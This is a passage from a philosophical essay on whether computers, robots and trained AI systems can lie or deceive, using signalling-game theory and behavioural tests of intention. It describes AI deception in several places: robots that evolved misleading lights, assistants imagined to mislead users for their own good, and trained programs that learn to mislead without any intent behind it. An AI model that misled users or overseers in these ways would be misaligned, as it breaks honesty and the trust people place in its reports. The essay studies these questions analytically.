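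In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) think that cases like these show that the definition is wrong. Their main example is Paro, a furry robot seal for older people in therapy. Its makers wanted a comforting object that would remind people of a pet. Some patients come to think it has feelings, and some people with dementia believe the same of ordinary dolls. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper had argued that Paro involves no deception, because nobody set out to make anyone believe it was a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey reply that we should look at the person who holds the false belief. In their view, a user who believes that a robot cares about her is being deceived, whatever its makers intended.

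Sharkey and Sharkey agree with Sætra that the robot itself is never responsible, and they discuss two experiments that match our two ways of producing a switching reporter. In one, Ronald Arkin and colleagues reported that robots had deceived an observer about their route, but programmers had coded that behaviour by hand. In the other, by Dario Floreano and colleagues, robots evolved the ability to send deceptive signals to other robots, but people had designed the setting and the objective that drove the evolution. Sharkey and Sharkey hold developers and sellers partly responsible for a harmful deception if they should have foreseen it, even if they didn't intend it. For sensitive uses, such as the care of small children, they want manufacturers to be required to show that a robot does no psychological harm before anyone may use it, much as drug companies must show that a drug is safe.

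This dispute is partly about what "deceive" means. Carson uses "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intention, and keeps "deceive" for the intentional cases. A defender of the traditional view can say that Paro misleads some patients and accept the rest of what Sharkey and Sharkey propose, including the rule about evidence. I don't think their examples refute the traditional definition, but they do show that it is a poor guide to what users need protection from, because a patient who thinks the seal loves her is equally mistaken whether or not anyone intended her to think so.

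### Can a computer lie?

The philosopher John Morris argued in 1976 that a computer could lie. Castro (2020), in *Lying, computers and self-awareness*, sets out Morris's case and rejects it. Morris gave three requirements: the liar must assert something, must believe something that contradicts it, and must want the listener to believe the assertion. Morris thought a printout counts as an assertion if readers take it as one in a suitable context, and that a programmer can build in a bias that serves as a kind of recorded wish. The belief requirement was harder to meet, because a computer only follows its program and so in a sense always believes what it prints. But Morris thought a program could disguise the relation between what it "intends" to do and what it announces.

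Castro finds these standards too weak, and the switching reporter suggests he is right. By Morris's standard for wanting, the six entries of the fixed table would be enough to count as a wish.

Castro then tries to prove that no computer can lie. He works with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of states, and fixed rules determine what it writes, how it moves and which state it enters next. The argument runs as follows:

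1. A device copies everything that a suspect machine reads and writes, and every move it makes, onto a second tape.
2. A checking machine reads this tape. It searches its own rules for one that would produce the symbol the suspect wrote, and notes which starting state that rule requires.
3. It does the same for the suspect's move.
4. If the two starting states agree, the suspect behaved as the checker's own rules would have it behave. If the checker can't find rules that make them agree, it declares that the suspect has lied.
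5. A human liar knows that he is lying, so a lying machine would have to run this check on itself.
6. When suspect and checker are the same machine, the rules it finds are the ones it has just used. The two states always agree, and the machine can never report that it is lying.

Castro concludes that a Turing machine can't know that it is lying, and therefore can't lie. He extends this to neural networks whose weights are rational numbers, since they can compute only what a Turing machine can.

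The weak point is the test in steps 1 to 4. It detects a difference between two sets of rules. Castro stipulates that the checker's rules are the true ones, and he concedes that the same procedure would detect mere disagreement. Any set of rules matches itself, so step 6 follows from the choice of test and has little to do with lying. Human liars would also pass the test, because a liar's conduct always fits the habits and motives that produced it.

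A liar who knows that he is lying compares what he says with what he believes, and a program can make the corresponding comparison between its report and its record:

```
report_and_log(X, Y):
    r = report_choosing(X, Y)
    if r == X:  write "matches record" in the private log
    else:       write "contradicts record" in the private log
    return r
```

When X is 2 and Y is 1, this program sends 0 and stores a private note that 0 contradicts its record. A Turing machine can easily do this without examining its own rules.

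Castro might answer that real knowledge of lying is knowledge about oneself, so the program would have to examine its own rules after all. Programs can do that too. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 what is now called the recursion theorem. Take any computable procedure Q that works on the text of a program together with an input x. There is then a program e that does to its own text what Q would do to it:

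$$e(x) = Q(\text{text of } e,\; x)\quad\text{for every input } x$$

Let Q be a procedure that finds the table in a program's text, compares each entry with the matching value of X, logs the false ones, and then returns the entry for the current input. By the theorem, some version of the fixed-table reporter does all this to its own table. It would log three of its six entries as false, those for Y = 1. This contradicts Castro's claim that no Turing machine can ever recognise its own lie. A related result, Rice's theorem, implies that no single procedure can tell for every possible program whether it will ever send a false report, but this program needs only six comparisons to check its own table.

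To rescue the argument, Castro would have to show that a log entry of this kind isn't knowledge, and that no program could have whatever is missing. He hints at this in his closing pages, where he describes self-awareness as something only the being who has it can recognise and suggests that no Turing machine can compute it. That may be so, but the comparison of rules and states doesn't support it, and he would need a separate argument about consciousness. The failure of his proof also doesn't show that computers can lie, because a log entry isn't obviously a belief, and the program that writes it still doesn't aim to influence what anyone believes.

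### Programs that model the hearer's beliefs

Programmers can give software the aim of deceiving, at least in a functional sense. De Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues (2003), in *Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?*, challenged the common assumption that software agents are sincere. Their sender plans each message by estimating its effect on the receiver's mind, taking into account the receiver's criteria for believing things, such as whether the content is plausible and how well informed the source seems. They implemented this method in a simulator called Mouth of Truth and applied it to a simplified version of Turing's imitation game, in which a player tries to make a questioner misidentify him. An evaluation study led them to revise part of the method.

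We could change the choosing version in the same way. Instead of predicting the bet directly, the program would estimate what the receiver will believe after each report, and then which bet will follow from that belief. It would now select 0 because 0 produces a false belief that leads to the best-paying bet. Adding the private log would also give it a record that the report is false, so the two changes together would close both gaps in the original program.

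Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, notes that most scholars think doing something intentionally, such as deceiving someone, requires both an attitude in favour of the result, such as a desire, and some knowledge or belief that one is bringing it about. He thinks artificial agents can have informational states and goals, so he sees no major obstacle to their meeting a modest version of both requirements.

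A defender of the traditional view has to name a further requirement for deception. He could say that the program's goal isn't its own, because somebody assigned it. But a press officer who lies for his employer is also working towards an assigned goal, so the defender would have to explain how the press officer makes that goal his own and why a program can't. He could say that intending requires consciousness, but then whether a sophisticated program can deceive would depend on whether it is conscious, which nobody knows how to test. Or he could say that a deceiver must be able to answer for what he does. Castelfranchi himself raised this possibility when he asked whether programs that reason about norms might one day be responsible agents, able to feel guilt.

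The view is very secure for the fixed table, fairly secure for the choosing version as it stands, and much less secure for a program that selects its reports by the false beliefs they will produce. Some researchers avoid the problem by defining intention through behaviour, so that nothing further inside the program is required.

### What ordinary people say about a lying robot

Kneer tested whether people without philosophical training share the reluctance of those who hold the traditional view. He recruited 399 people in the United States online and analysed the answers of the 333 who passed checks he had specified in advance. Each read a short story about Ken, who works at a hotel reception desk. Ken thinks that the manager, Mary, is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed. A guest asks for her, and Ken says that she isn't in the hotel. Ken was an experienced employee in some versions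 and an advanced robot that makes its own decisions in others. In half of the stories Mary was in her office, and in the other half she had just gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was accidentally true.

When the statement was false, 92 percent of people said that Ken lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75 percent said the human lied and 64 percent said the robot did, a difference that could be due to chance. In all four versions, roughly three quarters or more said that Ken intended to deceive. They said this significantly more often about the human than about the robot when the statement was true, but not when it was false. Almost everyone said that Ken actually deceived the guest when the statement was false, but fewer than one in five said so when it was true. People blamed the robot about as much as the human.

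These answers are good evidence about the word "lie". The traditional definition is meant to capture what people mean by the word, and most of Kneer's participants readily applied it to a robot. Most also called the accidentally true statement a lie, as the definition implies. These results count against the view that "the robot lied" is a misuse of English.

These findings can't show that any robot has intentions. The story tells participants what Ken *thinks*, so it already assumes that the robot has beliefs, which philosophers dispute. The participants were not asked about a table with six entries. People's willingness to ascribe intentions also varies with the subject. Kneer cites another experiment in which people were unwilling to say that an AI system wanted to make a painting, even when they accepted the result as art. He grants that robots may lack intentions in a demanding philosophical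 sense, but argues that this matters little in practice because the everyday understanding determines how people treat robots. That is reasonable as an account of how people will react to a lying machine, but it doesn't settle whether they are right to ascribe intentions to it.

Kneer called for replications with other stories and with physical robots. A later study instead compared three kinds of robot deception. According to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, each of the 498 participants read about a robot that lied about the outside world, one that concealed an ability it had, or one that seemed to have an ability it lacked. They rated concealment as the most deceptive and approved of it least. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) adds that people found a lie acceptable when it spared someone pain, and that they usually blamed third parties such as developers.

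This fits the tool argument better than Kneer's result does, but the two studies don't contradict each other. Kneer asked only how much blame Ken deserved, so his participants had no chance to blame the company that built him. Blaming the machine may also reduce blame for the people who use it. Kneer reports that he and Stuart found this effect in their experiments, and he warns that people who use robots for deceptive marketing or political smear campaigns could get off too lightly.

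## The view that a signal deceives if it works by misleading

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* eat males of another genus, *Photinus*. To attract one, a *Photuris* female copies the flashes that a *Photinus* female gives when she is ready to mate, and the male flies down to her. The *Photuris* female presumably has no intentions about what the male believes, yet biologists call this deception, and most people would agree. *Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) collects many similar cases. The western hog-nosed snake, for example, behaves like a venomous snake, and if that doesn't work, it plays dead and gives off a smell of decay. If these animals deceive, then deception doesn't require an intention, and a program without intentions could also deceive.

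Fallis and Lewis quote and criticise an influential definition of this kind of deception from Brian Skyrms's book *Signals* (2010). For Skyrms, a signal carries information about a state of the world if receiving it changes the probability of that state. It carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises that of a false one. Skyrms calls it deception when a sender systematically sends misinformation that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. The probabilities measure only how likely each state is, given the signal. They needn't be anybody's beliefs, because he wanted a theory that would cover even bacteria.

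The benefit requirement separates deception from error, as intention does in the traditional definition. The faulty sensor from earlier misleads its receiver one time in ten, but nobody would call it a deceiver. Fallis and Lewis argue that a benefit explains why a misleading signal recurs. A *Photuris* female who attracts more males eats better and leaves more offspring that flash as she did, which is why the flashes continue to mislead males. Nothing similar sustains the sensor's errors.

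Fallis and Lewis drop the requirement that the receiver lose something. A white lie told to spare someone embarrassment benefits him and still deceives him. And the point of mentioning benefits was to explain why the sender keeps sending the signal, which the receiver's loss doesn't help explain.

### Measuring how far a report misleads

Skyrms measures information in bits. In his formula, as Artiga and Paternotte give it, the information that a message *m* carries about a state *q* is

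$$I(m,q)=\log_2\frac{P(q\mid m)}{P(q)}$$

This is positive if the message makes *q* more likely and negative if it makes *q* less likely. In the switching reporter's game, each value of X starts with probability 1/3. At a switch rate of one in ten, a true report raises the probability of the true value to 0.9, a gain of 1.43 bits. A false report lowers it to 0.1, a loss of 1.74 bits. Over many rounds, the average is

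$$0.9\times 1.433-0.1\times 1.737\approx 1.12 \text{ bits}$$

A reporter that always told the truth would supply 1.58 bits per round, so the receiver still gets about 70 percent of the available information. A program can therefore deceive its receiver and still be well worth listening to overall.

Now suppose that Y is 1 more often, so that the switch rate rises to 0.4. A false report then raises the probability of the true value from 1/3 to 0.4, because it rules out one of the two wrong numbers and some of that number's probability goes to the true value. By the formula, the receiver gains 0.26 bits about the truth. But the reported number now has a probability of 0.6, so he bets on it and loses. This happens at any switch rate between one third and one half. If misleading someone means only lowering the probability of the truth, this reporter never misleads the receiver, although it causes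 him to bet wrongly two times in five and earns double each time.

A commenter on *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* gives the same example with people. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be to the north, east, south or west. Two thirds of the witnesses he might meet want to help him, and the rest want to hinder him as much as they can. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so he is better informed on that point. But his probability for south rises to 2/3, so he walks directly away from the object.

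Skyrms's definition does cover these lies under its other clause, because each lie raises the probability of a false state. But that clause also covers much that isn't misleading. Fallis and Lewis give the example of a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups. You lift the third cup and find nothing. If the ball is actually under the second cup, the probability of the false state in which it is under the first has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. Skyrms's test therefore counts what you saw as misinformation, even though you have only learned that the ball isn't under the third cup.

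The mistake affects one of Skyrms's main conclusions. He describes a game that Fallis and Lewis retell with an imaginary species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic. A male does best if he mates with a terrestrial female on land or an amphibious one in the water, which gives him a payoff of 10 and her a payoff of 2. Both kinds of female prefer the beach, where the female gets 10 and the male gets 8. If both kinds send the same signal, he can't tell them apart. Guessing would give him 5 on average, so he settles for the beach. Skyrms counts this as deception, and he uses a modified version in which every signal works this way to argue against Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible. Fallis and Lewis reply that the male, like someone who has lifted the empty cup, is nearer the truth than he was, even though the female has withheld something from him.

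They propose instead that a signal misleads when it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate as a whole. That requires a measure of accuracy, and there is no agreement on which is right. The logarithmic measure looks only at the probability of the true state, as the calculation above did. The Brier measure looks at all of them. For each state, it takes the difference between its probability and 1 if the state is true, or 0 if it is false, squares the difference, and adds up the results, so that a higher total is worse. Before any report, the receiver of the switching reporter's signals scores 0.67. After a false report, he scores as follows:

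| Switch rate | Probability of the true value | Change in bits | Brier total (0.67 before) | Receiver's bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −1.74 | 1.62 | loses |
| 40% | 0.40 | +0.26 | 0.72 | loses |
| 45% | 0.45 | +0.43 | 0.61 | loses |

At 10 percent, the false report is misleading by both measures. At 40 percent it is misleading by only one, and above about 42 percent by neither, though the receiver would still call it misleading. Fallis and Lewis stay neutral between the measures because their own examples come out the same under either, but the choice can change the verdict for a reporter that switches often.

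An alternative test is whether the report led the receiver to a worse decision than he would have made without it. This test classifies the switching reporter correctly at every rate below one half, because a receiver with no report would win a third of these bets. But it misses cases where a person believes a lie and, for some unrelated reason, does what he would have done anyway.

### What counts as a benefit

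Fallis and Lewis also think that Skyrms compares the sender's payoff with the wrong alternative. He asks whether she does better than she would if the receiver knew the truth. In another of their games, an amphibious female who passes for terrestrial gets 4 and would get nothing if the male knew what she was, so she benefits by Skyrms's test. But she would get 12 if all the females sent the same uninformative signal, because the male would then go to the beach. Even among the signals she uses, this one gives her less than the average of 4.5, so natural selection would make it rarer. It could be a mistake that hasn't died out yet. Fallis and Lewis want a benefit that explains why the signal persists, either because it belongs to an equilibrium or because evolution is making it more common.

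At a switch rate of one in ten, the switching reporter deceives by Fallis and Lewis's standard, whichever of these comparisons we use. When Y is 1, a false report earns the program more than a true one. It also earns more than an uninformative report, which would leave the receiver to guess and earn the program 1 on average. The policy is also part of an equilibrium, as we saw. The standard doesn't refer to the code, so the fixed table and the choosing version both deceive by it.

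Their own main example of deception is less convincing. The terrestrial and amphibious females from the first game now each have their own signal, but they send the other kind's signal two times in nine. An amphibious female who does this misleads the male into thinking she is probably terrestrial. He still takes her to the beach, because a guaranteed 8 is better than a 7/9 chance of 10. She gets 10 and he gets 8, just as they would if both kinds of female sent the same signal and left him with even odds. She benefits because he is unsure, and misleading him doesn't increase that benefit. In clear cases of deception, such as the firefly, the sender benefits by misleading the receiver. Here the connection between misleading and benefiting seems too loose to count as deception.

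### When the receiver already allows for the lie

Suppose someone repeatedly says "dog" to a child, pointing to a dog four times out of five and to a tree the fifth time. Davis asks in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* whether the word means "dog" and the speaker lies one time in five, or whether it means "probably a dog, possibly a tree". In a signalling game, a signal's meaning is just its effect on the receiver's probabilities. That favours the second reading, in which the speaker never lied.

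Davis works through an example with two imaginary firefly species. A male enters a new part of the forest, which contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a male who sees a flash can be certain that a mate is there. Then a mutant predator copies the flash. When the male sees it, his probability that a predator is there falls from 1/6 to 0, even though one is in front of him, and she eats him. Everyone can agree that this misleads him.

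Over many generations the males adapt. A flash now rules out only the empty forest, leaving a 2/3 probability of a mate and a 1/3 probability of a predator. When a predator flashes, the male's probability of a predator doubles from 1/6 to 1/3, so his belief becomes more accurate. Fallis and Lewis accept that the flash, though it seems deceptive, is only sneaky at this equilibrium, like other ways of not revealing the whole truth. Davis compares this with an executive who said that everyone in his company lied all the time and asked whether it was still a lie if everyone knew.

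The switching reporter raises the same problem. In the round where X is 2 and Y is 1, the reporter sends 0, which lowers the probability of X = 2 from 1/3 to 1/10. But the full state of the world includes Y, and the probability that X is 2 and Y is 1 rises from 1/30 to 1/10. The false report therefore makes the true state three times as likely. When a reporter follows a fixed rule and the receiver knows it, each report only eliminates states in which the reporter wouldn't have sent it. The probability of the true state then never falls, so if we measure by the full state, no such reporter ever misleads such a receiver.

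The solution is to ask what the receiver was trying to learn. Another commenter on Davis's essay imagines a population in which 49 percent are good and truthful, 49 percent are evil and truthful, and 2 percent are evil liars. You ask a stranger whether he is good, and he says yes. If he is an evil liar, his answer has raised the probability that he is one from 2 percent to about 4. But it has also raised the probability that he is good, which is what you asked about, from 49 percent to 96. The receiver in the switching game bets on X and doesn't need to know the exact combination of X and Y, so the false report misleads him about the thing he bets on. The same reasoning can be applied to the firefly. If all that matters to the male is whether there is a mate, the predator's flash lowers the probability that there isn't one from 2/3 to 1/3, so it misleads him even at the equilibrium.

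This repair seems right, but it means we can't tell from a log of signals and states alone whether a signal misleads. We also need to know the receiver's question, and two receivers of the same report may have different questions.

Fallis and Lewis discuss two other proposals, both based on how a signal is normally used. Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests that a use of a signal is deceptive if the receiver would abandon his response to the signal once that use became common enough. The switching reporter's false reports fit this, since the receiver stops betting on the reported number once more than half of the reports are false. Gregory McWhirter suggests that a sender deceives when she profits from using a signal differently from the average sender. Strangely, this means that if a company installs one switching reporter among a thousand truthful ones, that program deceives, but if the company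 then replaces all the others with switching reporters too, none of them deceives, because none departs from the average.

Skyrms and Barrett have a better answer, which derives a signal's meaning from the situations in which sender and receiver want the same thing. A mate and an approaching male both gain if he finds her, and in those encounters the flash correlates with the presence of a mate. The flash therefore means "mate here" even when a predator sends it, so the predator's flash is false however well the males have adapted. In the switching game, the two sides have the same interest whenever Y is 0, and in those rounds a report of 0 correlates with X = 0. A report of 0 therefore means that X is 0, and it is false when the program sends it while X is 2. The switch rate no longer matters, so the problem with rates between one third and one half disappears.

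On this account, lies depend on honest communication. Davis compares a lie to a hole, which can't exist without something around it. If the two sides never had a common interest, their signals would mean nothing and couldn't be used to lie. But this account is only a test of whether a signal is false. The faulty sensor's wrong readings are false in the same sense, so a definition of deception must also rule out accidents.

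The philosopher Manolo Martínez argues against looking for deceptive signals. He compares the sender and receiver to two ends of a communication channel that build a code together, and says a single codeword can't be deceptive any more than a word in the dictionary can. Davis (2021), in *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, grants that both sides shape the code. In this framework, a health agency that advises the public against masks to save the supply for doctors is only adjusting a channel between states of the world and actions. But Davis thinks we can still distinguish a code that helps its users track the world from one that serves to control what they do. This distinction reintroduces purpose, though the purpose needn't be conscious.

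### Deception as a function

Artiga and Paternotte define deception by function instead of by the sender's benefit. Something is deceptive, in their view, if it has the function of producing misinformation and does produce it. By a thing's function they mean the effect that explains why it exists. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. A screwdriver has its function because somebody made it to drive screws, even if nobody ever uses it.

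This view rules out accidents without referring to who gains. When a capuchin monkey mistakes a shadow for a predator and gives the alarm, he misinforms the others, but that isn't why capuchins have alarm calls. *Photuris* females, however, flash as they do because such flashes misinformed males in earlier generations.

Artiga and Paternotte want to leave gains and losses out of the definition of deception because human lies come with every combination of them. Some lies help both sides, and some hurt the liar and help the person who hears them. A spiteful person may spread a false rumour that damages his own reputation along with his victim's. They admit that they know of no animals that harm themselves by deceiving others, so they make up examples, such as a monkey that gives a familiar alarm call to save its relatives from a different predator that only it can detect. Made-up examples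 are enough to show that the definition shouldn't rule out such cases. Among programs, we don't have to make up an example, because Castelfranchi expected personal assistants that would mislead their users for the users' own good. Such assistants could gain nothing by it and would still have the function of misleading.

Vladimir Krstić applies the functional account to people. On his view, a person deceives when the function of her behaviour is to mislead, whether or not she intends it. Women in Renaissance Venice put belladonna in their eyes because large pupils made them look beautiful. Researchers have since found that pupils widen when someone is sexually aroused, and Krstić thinks that men found wide pupils attractive for that reason. If so, the drops worked by giving men the false impression that the women were aroused, although the women didn't know this. Krstić calls such behaviour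 deceptive, and keeps "deceitful" for people who intend to mislead.

His distinction between a result and how it is achieved applies well to programs. The choosing version of the switching reporter doesn't represent anyone's false belief, but it may still get its payoff through false beliefs, just as the drops worked through an impression that the women knew nothing about.

The functional definition originally didn't say what "misinformation" is, and critics used that against it. If misinformation means false belief, insects can't be deceived, assuming they have no beliefs. If it means raising the probability of something false, the empty cup example is a problem again. So are monarch and viceroy butterflies, which look alike and both taste bad, so a bird that has tried one avoids both. Seeing a monarch raises the probability that the butterfly is a viceroy, yet neither species is fooling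 the bird about anything important.

Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, argue that deception is one kind of mimicry. A mimic's function is to put the receiver into the state that a model would produce, by partly copying that model. The mimic is deceptive if that state represents something false. A stick insect deceives a bird because it produces the state that a twig would produce, and there is no twig. Bad-tasting butterflies that copy each other don't deceive the bird, because the state they produce, roughly "this tastes bad", is true. A liar copies what an honest speaker would say, even if nobody has ever said that sentence before. Some animals also copy a type rather than a particular model, like the caterpillar that resembles a snake of no known species.

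The switching reporter is a mimic, because the 0 that it sends when X is 2 is identical to the 0 that it sends when X is 0 and puts the receiver into the same state. The account also covers misleading truths, since it requires falsehood in the receiver's state and not in the signal. In one of Artiga and Paternotte's examples, a double bluff, I truthfully tell you that a road is dangerous, knowing that you don't trust me and will conclude that it is safe. But they now say that keeping a receiver from learning a truth is deception only if it produces or maintains a false state in him. So a program that sends eight file names and says nothing about the two missing files deceives only if the receiver takes the list to be complete.

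On this view, the receiver must be able to represent the world in some way, but a very simple capacity is enough. Even bacteria count if they have some minimal form of cognition. So a short program that places bets might also be deceived, if one of its variables has the function of representing X.

### Where a program's function comes from

The most obvious source of a signal's function is an author. If someone filled in the fixed table so that receivers would bet wrongly, they gave those entries the function of misleading. This is true on both the functional view and the traditional one.

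A program's false reports can have the function of misleading even if its author wanted no one misled. Suppose a programmer copies the program's payoffs from a sales plan without noticing what they reward. When the program first runs, its false reports are a by-product and have no function yet. But suppose the owner then tries it next to a truthful reporter, sees that it earns 1.1 per round instead of 1, and keeps it for that reason. The false reports now explain why the program is still in use, so they have acquired the function of misleading, although the owner may not know that any reports are false.

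A loose wire can acquire the same function. While its errors play no part in why it is there, the device malfunctions but doesn't deceive. If the owner leaves the wire loose because the readings bring in more money, the account has to call the device deceptive from then on. This is a principled way to distinguish the wire from the table, and a more useful one than asking whether somebody meant to deceive, though it may sound odd. It also implies that inspecting a device can't settle whether it deceives, because two identical programs can differ in this if people kept them for different reasons.

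Training works much as natural selection does. In Skyrms and Barrett's simulation, the habit of giving false alarms existed because receivers had fled from earlier ones, and no programmer had to intend it.

Dario Floreano, Sara Mitri, Laurent Keller and colleagues showed something similar with robots, in experiments published in 2007 and 2009. In the first, groups of ten robots searched an arena that held a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only from close by. It gained points for time spent at the food and lost points for time spent at the poison. Each robot could also turn on a blue light that the others could see. An artificial genome determined how a small neural network linked the robot's sensors to its wheels and light. The researchers ran 100 groups at a time through 500 generations, mostly in simulation, and bred each generation from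 the highest-scoring genomes of the last.

When the robots in a group were closely related, or when the researchers selected whole groups for their joint score, the blue lights came to help robots find the food. When unrelated robots competed individually, they evolved to shine their lights far from the food. In 17 of 20 repeats, the other robots were still attracted to blue light, and the groups did worse than groups without lights. According to the researchers, the attraction probably evolved because robots in the early generations flashed at random but stayed at the food once they had found it. Blue light was therefore brightest near the food, and heading towards it helped robots find the food. The misleading lights exploited a response that had evolved while the lights were still informative, much as one would expect from Skyrms and Barrett's account of meaning.

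The 2009 experiment followed this competition more closely. Once the robots were good at finding food, the light from those already feeding showed others where it was, and they crowded in. Selection then favoured robots that stayed dark near the food. By the end, about 60 percent never lit up there, while the rest still did at least occasionally. As the lights became less informative, a robot gained less by hiding its own, until there was hardly any selection for further concealment.

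On the functional account, the robots that lit up far from food deceived the others, and those that turned their lights off near it mostly just withheld information. The researchers had asked only for a high score, and neither the scoring rule nor the code included anything about misleading others.

### Does this count too much as deception?

Definitions of this kind have become common in AI research because they don't depend on whether a program has intentions. The 2025 survey *AI Deception*, by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, borrows from the study of animal signals. It counts a system as deceptive when its behaviour causes false beliefs in people or other systems and the system benefits as a result.

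Critics object that this stretches the word too far. Davis (2020), in *Algorithmic Intent*, defends a similarly broad use of "intent", which he would apply to whatever lies behind behaviour that systematically brings about a recognisable goal. He points out that we say a computer sorts a list, even though it doesn't intend to put anything in order the way someone sorting her bookshelf does. He likewise calls the firefly's flash plainly deceptive. A commenter replied that by this standard a man has pale skin because he "intends" to get more vitamin D from the sun, and that inattentive readers will take "intent" in its usual sense.

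The word "deceive" carries similar risks. On Krstić's view, a television presenter who wears make-up to look younger deceives his audience, and so does someone wearing red lipstick. Defenders can consistently reply that deception needn't be wrong. But most people who hear that a program deceives take it as a reason to worry, and that reason is weak if the word also covers wearing lipstick. Cailin O'Connor, whom Davis quotes in *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, suggests that our judgments about deception come from the human case and may not rest on a single neat concept.

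The charge is stronger against definitions that mention only a false belief and a benefit. Read literally, such a definition counts the loose wire as deceptive from its first day, because its false readings happen to raise the payoff. Artiga and Paternotte's definition excludes the wire until somebody keeps it for that reason, and likewise excludes a chatbot's lucky mistakes. But to apply their definition to a trained system, we have to know which of its habits survived training because they misled someone. A user who has only the system's reports can't find this out, though the company that trained it may be able to.

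## The view that intention can be read from behaviour

Someone who can't see how a program was trained can still ask what it would do if its circumstances changed. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants but wouldn't if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them to make them grow. We can work out her intention without looking inside her head, and some AI researchers think we can do the same with programs. They accept the traditional view that deception requires beliefs and an intention, but they define both by what a system would do under changed conditions.

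Sahbane and colleagues define belief and intention in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim is false. It intends an effect if it would have been content with another policy if the effect had been certain to happen anyway. A sender deceives a receiver about a claim if the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver falsely believes the claim, and the sender doesn't believe it.

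### How the test for intention works

The test separates what someone wants from what merely comes with it. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If something else were going to destroy the car anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. More formally, an agent chose its policy in order to cause an effect if

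$$\text{payoff of the actual policy}\;\le\;\text{payoff of the alternative with the effect guaranteed}$$

where both payoffs are averages over everything the agent is uncertain about.

The steps towards a goal count as intended too. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans first, and it would skip that step if the beans were certain to arrive. Sometimes behaviour changes only if several effects are guaranteed together. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction. Any two of these would be enough to make her give, but one alone wouldn't. If one were certain anyway, she would still give for the other two, but if two were certain, she would keep her money. Under the test, she intends every effect that belongs to one of the smallest sets whose guarantee would change her decision. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a set, so she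 intends them all. She doesn't intend to get the charity's newsletter, which belongs to none of these sets.

Lawyers need a test of intention because some acts are crimes only if someone does them for a certain purpose. American law, for example, forbids "spoofing" in financial markets, which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can accept it. Such orders give other traders a false impression of supply or demand. A trading program might learn to do this without anyone telling it to, and a regulator would then have to decide whether the program intended to cancel its orders when it placed them.

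Ward and colleagues list seven requirements from Hal Ashton's proposed definitions of intent for algorithms. The agent must have foreseen the result, though it needn't have thought it likely. A failed attempt still counts, and intent depends on how the agent saw the situation. Ward and colleagues' own test meets most of these requirements but leaves out what lawyers call indirect intent. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends the passengers' deaths, although he would be just as happy if they survived. This omission matters for deception. Suppose a program shortens its reports to save money, and its own model predicts that readers will misunderstand the short versions. The program would shorten them whether or not readers misunderstood them, so by this test it doesn't intend the misunderstanding.

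### The war game

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate their definition of deception with a game between a signaller and an opponent who may attack it. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats, and the opponent sees this before deciding whether to attack. The opponent gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and otherwise gets nothing. The signaller gets 2 if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 for the move that suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. Its total payoffs are:

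| Signaller | Defends, no attack | Defends, attack | Retreats, no attack | Retreats, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Weak | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the opponent attacks only signallers that retreat. A strong signaller does best by defending, which earns it 3. A weak one earns 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends as well. Since every signaller defends, an opponent that sees a defence still assigns probability 0.9 to the signaller being strong, and does best not to attack. Neither side can gain by changing its policy while the other keeps its own.

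When the signaller is weak, the opponent doesn't attack, which is also what it would do if it had observed that the signaller was strong. If it had observed that the signaller was weak, it would have attacked. So it falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

To check the signaller's intention, we compare its policy of always defending with the honest policy of defending only when strong. A weak signaller earns 2 by defending and 1 by retreating. If the opponent were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would earn 3 by retreating, so it would retreat. It therefore defends in order to prevent the attack. Averaged over weak and strong signallers, always defending earns 2.9, honesty earns 2.8, and honesty with no risk of attack would earn 3.

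The remaining condition is that the signaller doesn't believe the false claim, which here is that it is strong. The paper mistakenly says that the signaller doesn't believe it is weak. The weak signaller doesn't believe it is strong either, because it would then have to act differently on observing that it was weak, and it has observed this and still defends.

By the same reasoning, though, the weak signaller doesn't believe that it is weak, because it would defend in either case. Under the definition, a perfect bluffer therefore has no belief about its own type, even though it has observed that type. This makes the last condition very easy to meet, so the definition has to rely mainly on the condition on intention to exclude cases that aren't deception. For example, a signaller that can't observe its own type and always defends doesn't believe that it is strong either, but it isn't bluffing.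 The definition excludes this case only because retreating would earn the signaller an average of 2.1 even if nobody ever attacked, so it would still defend.

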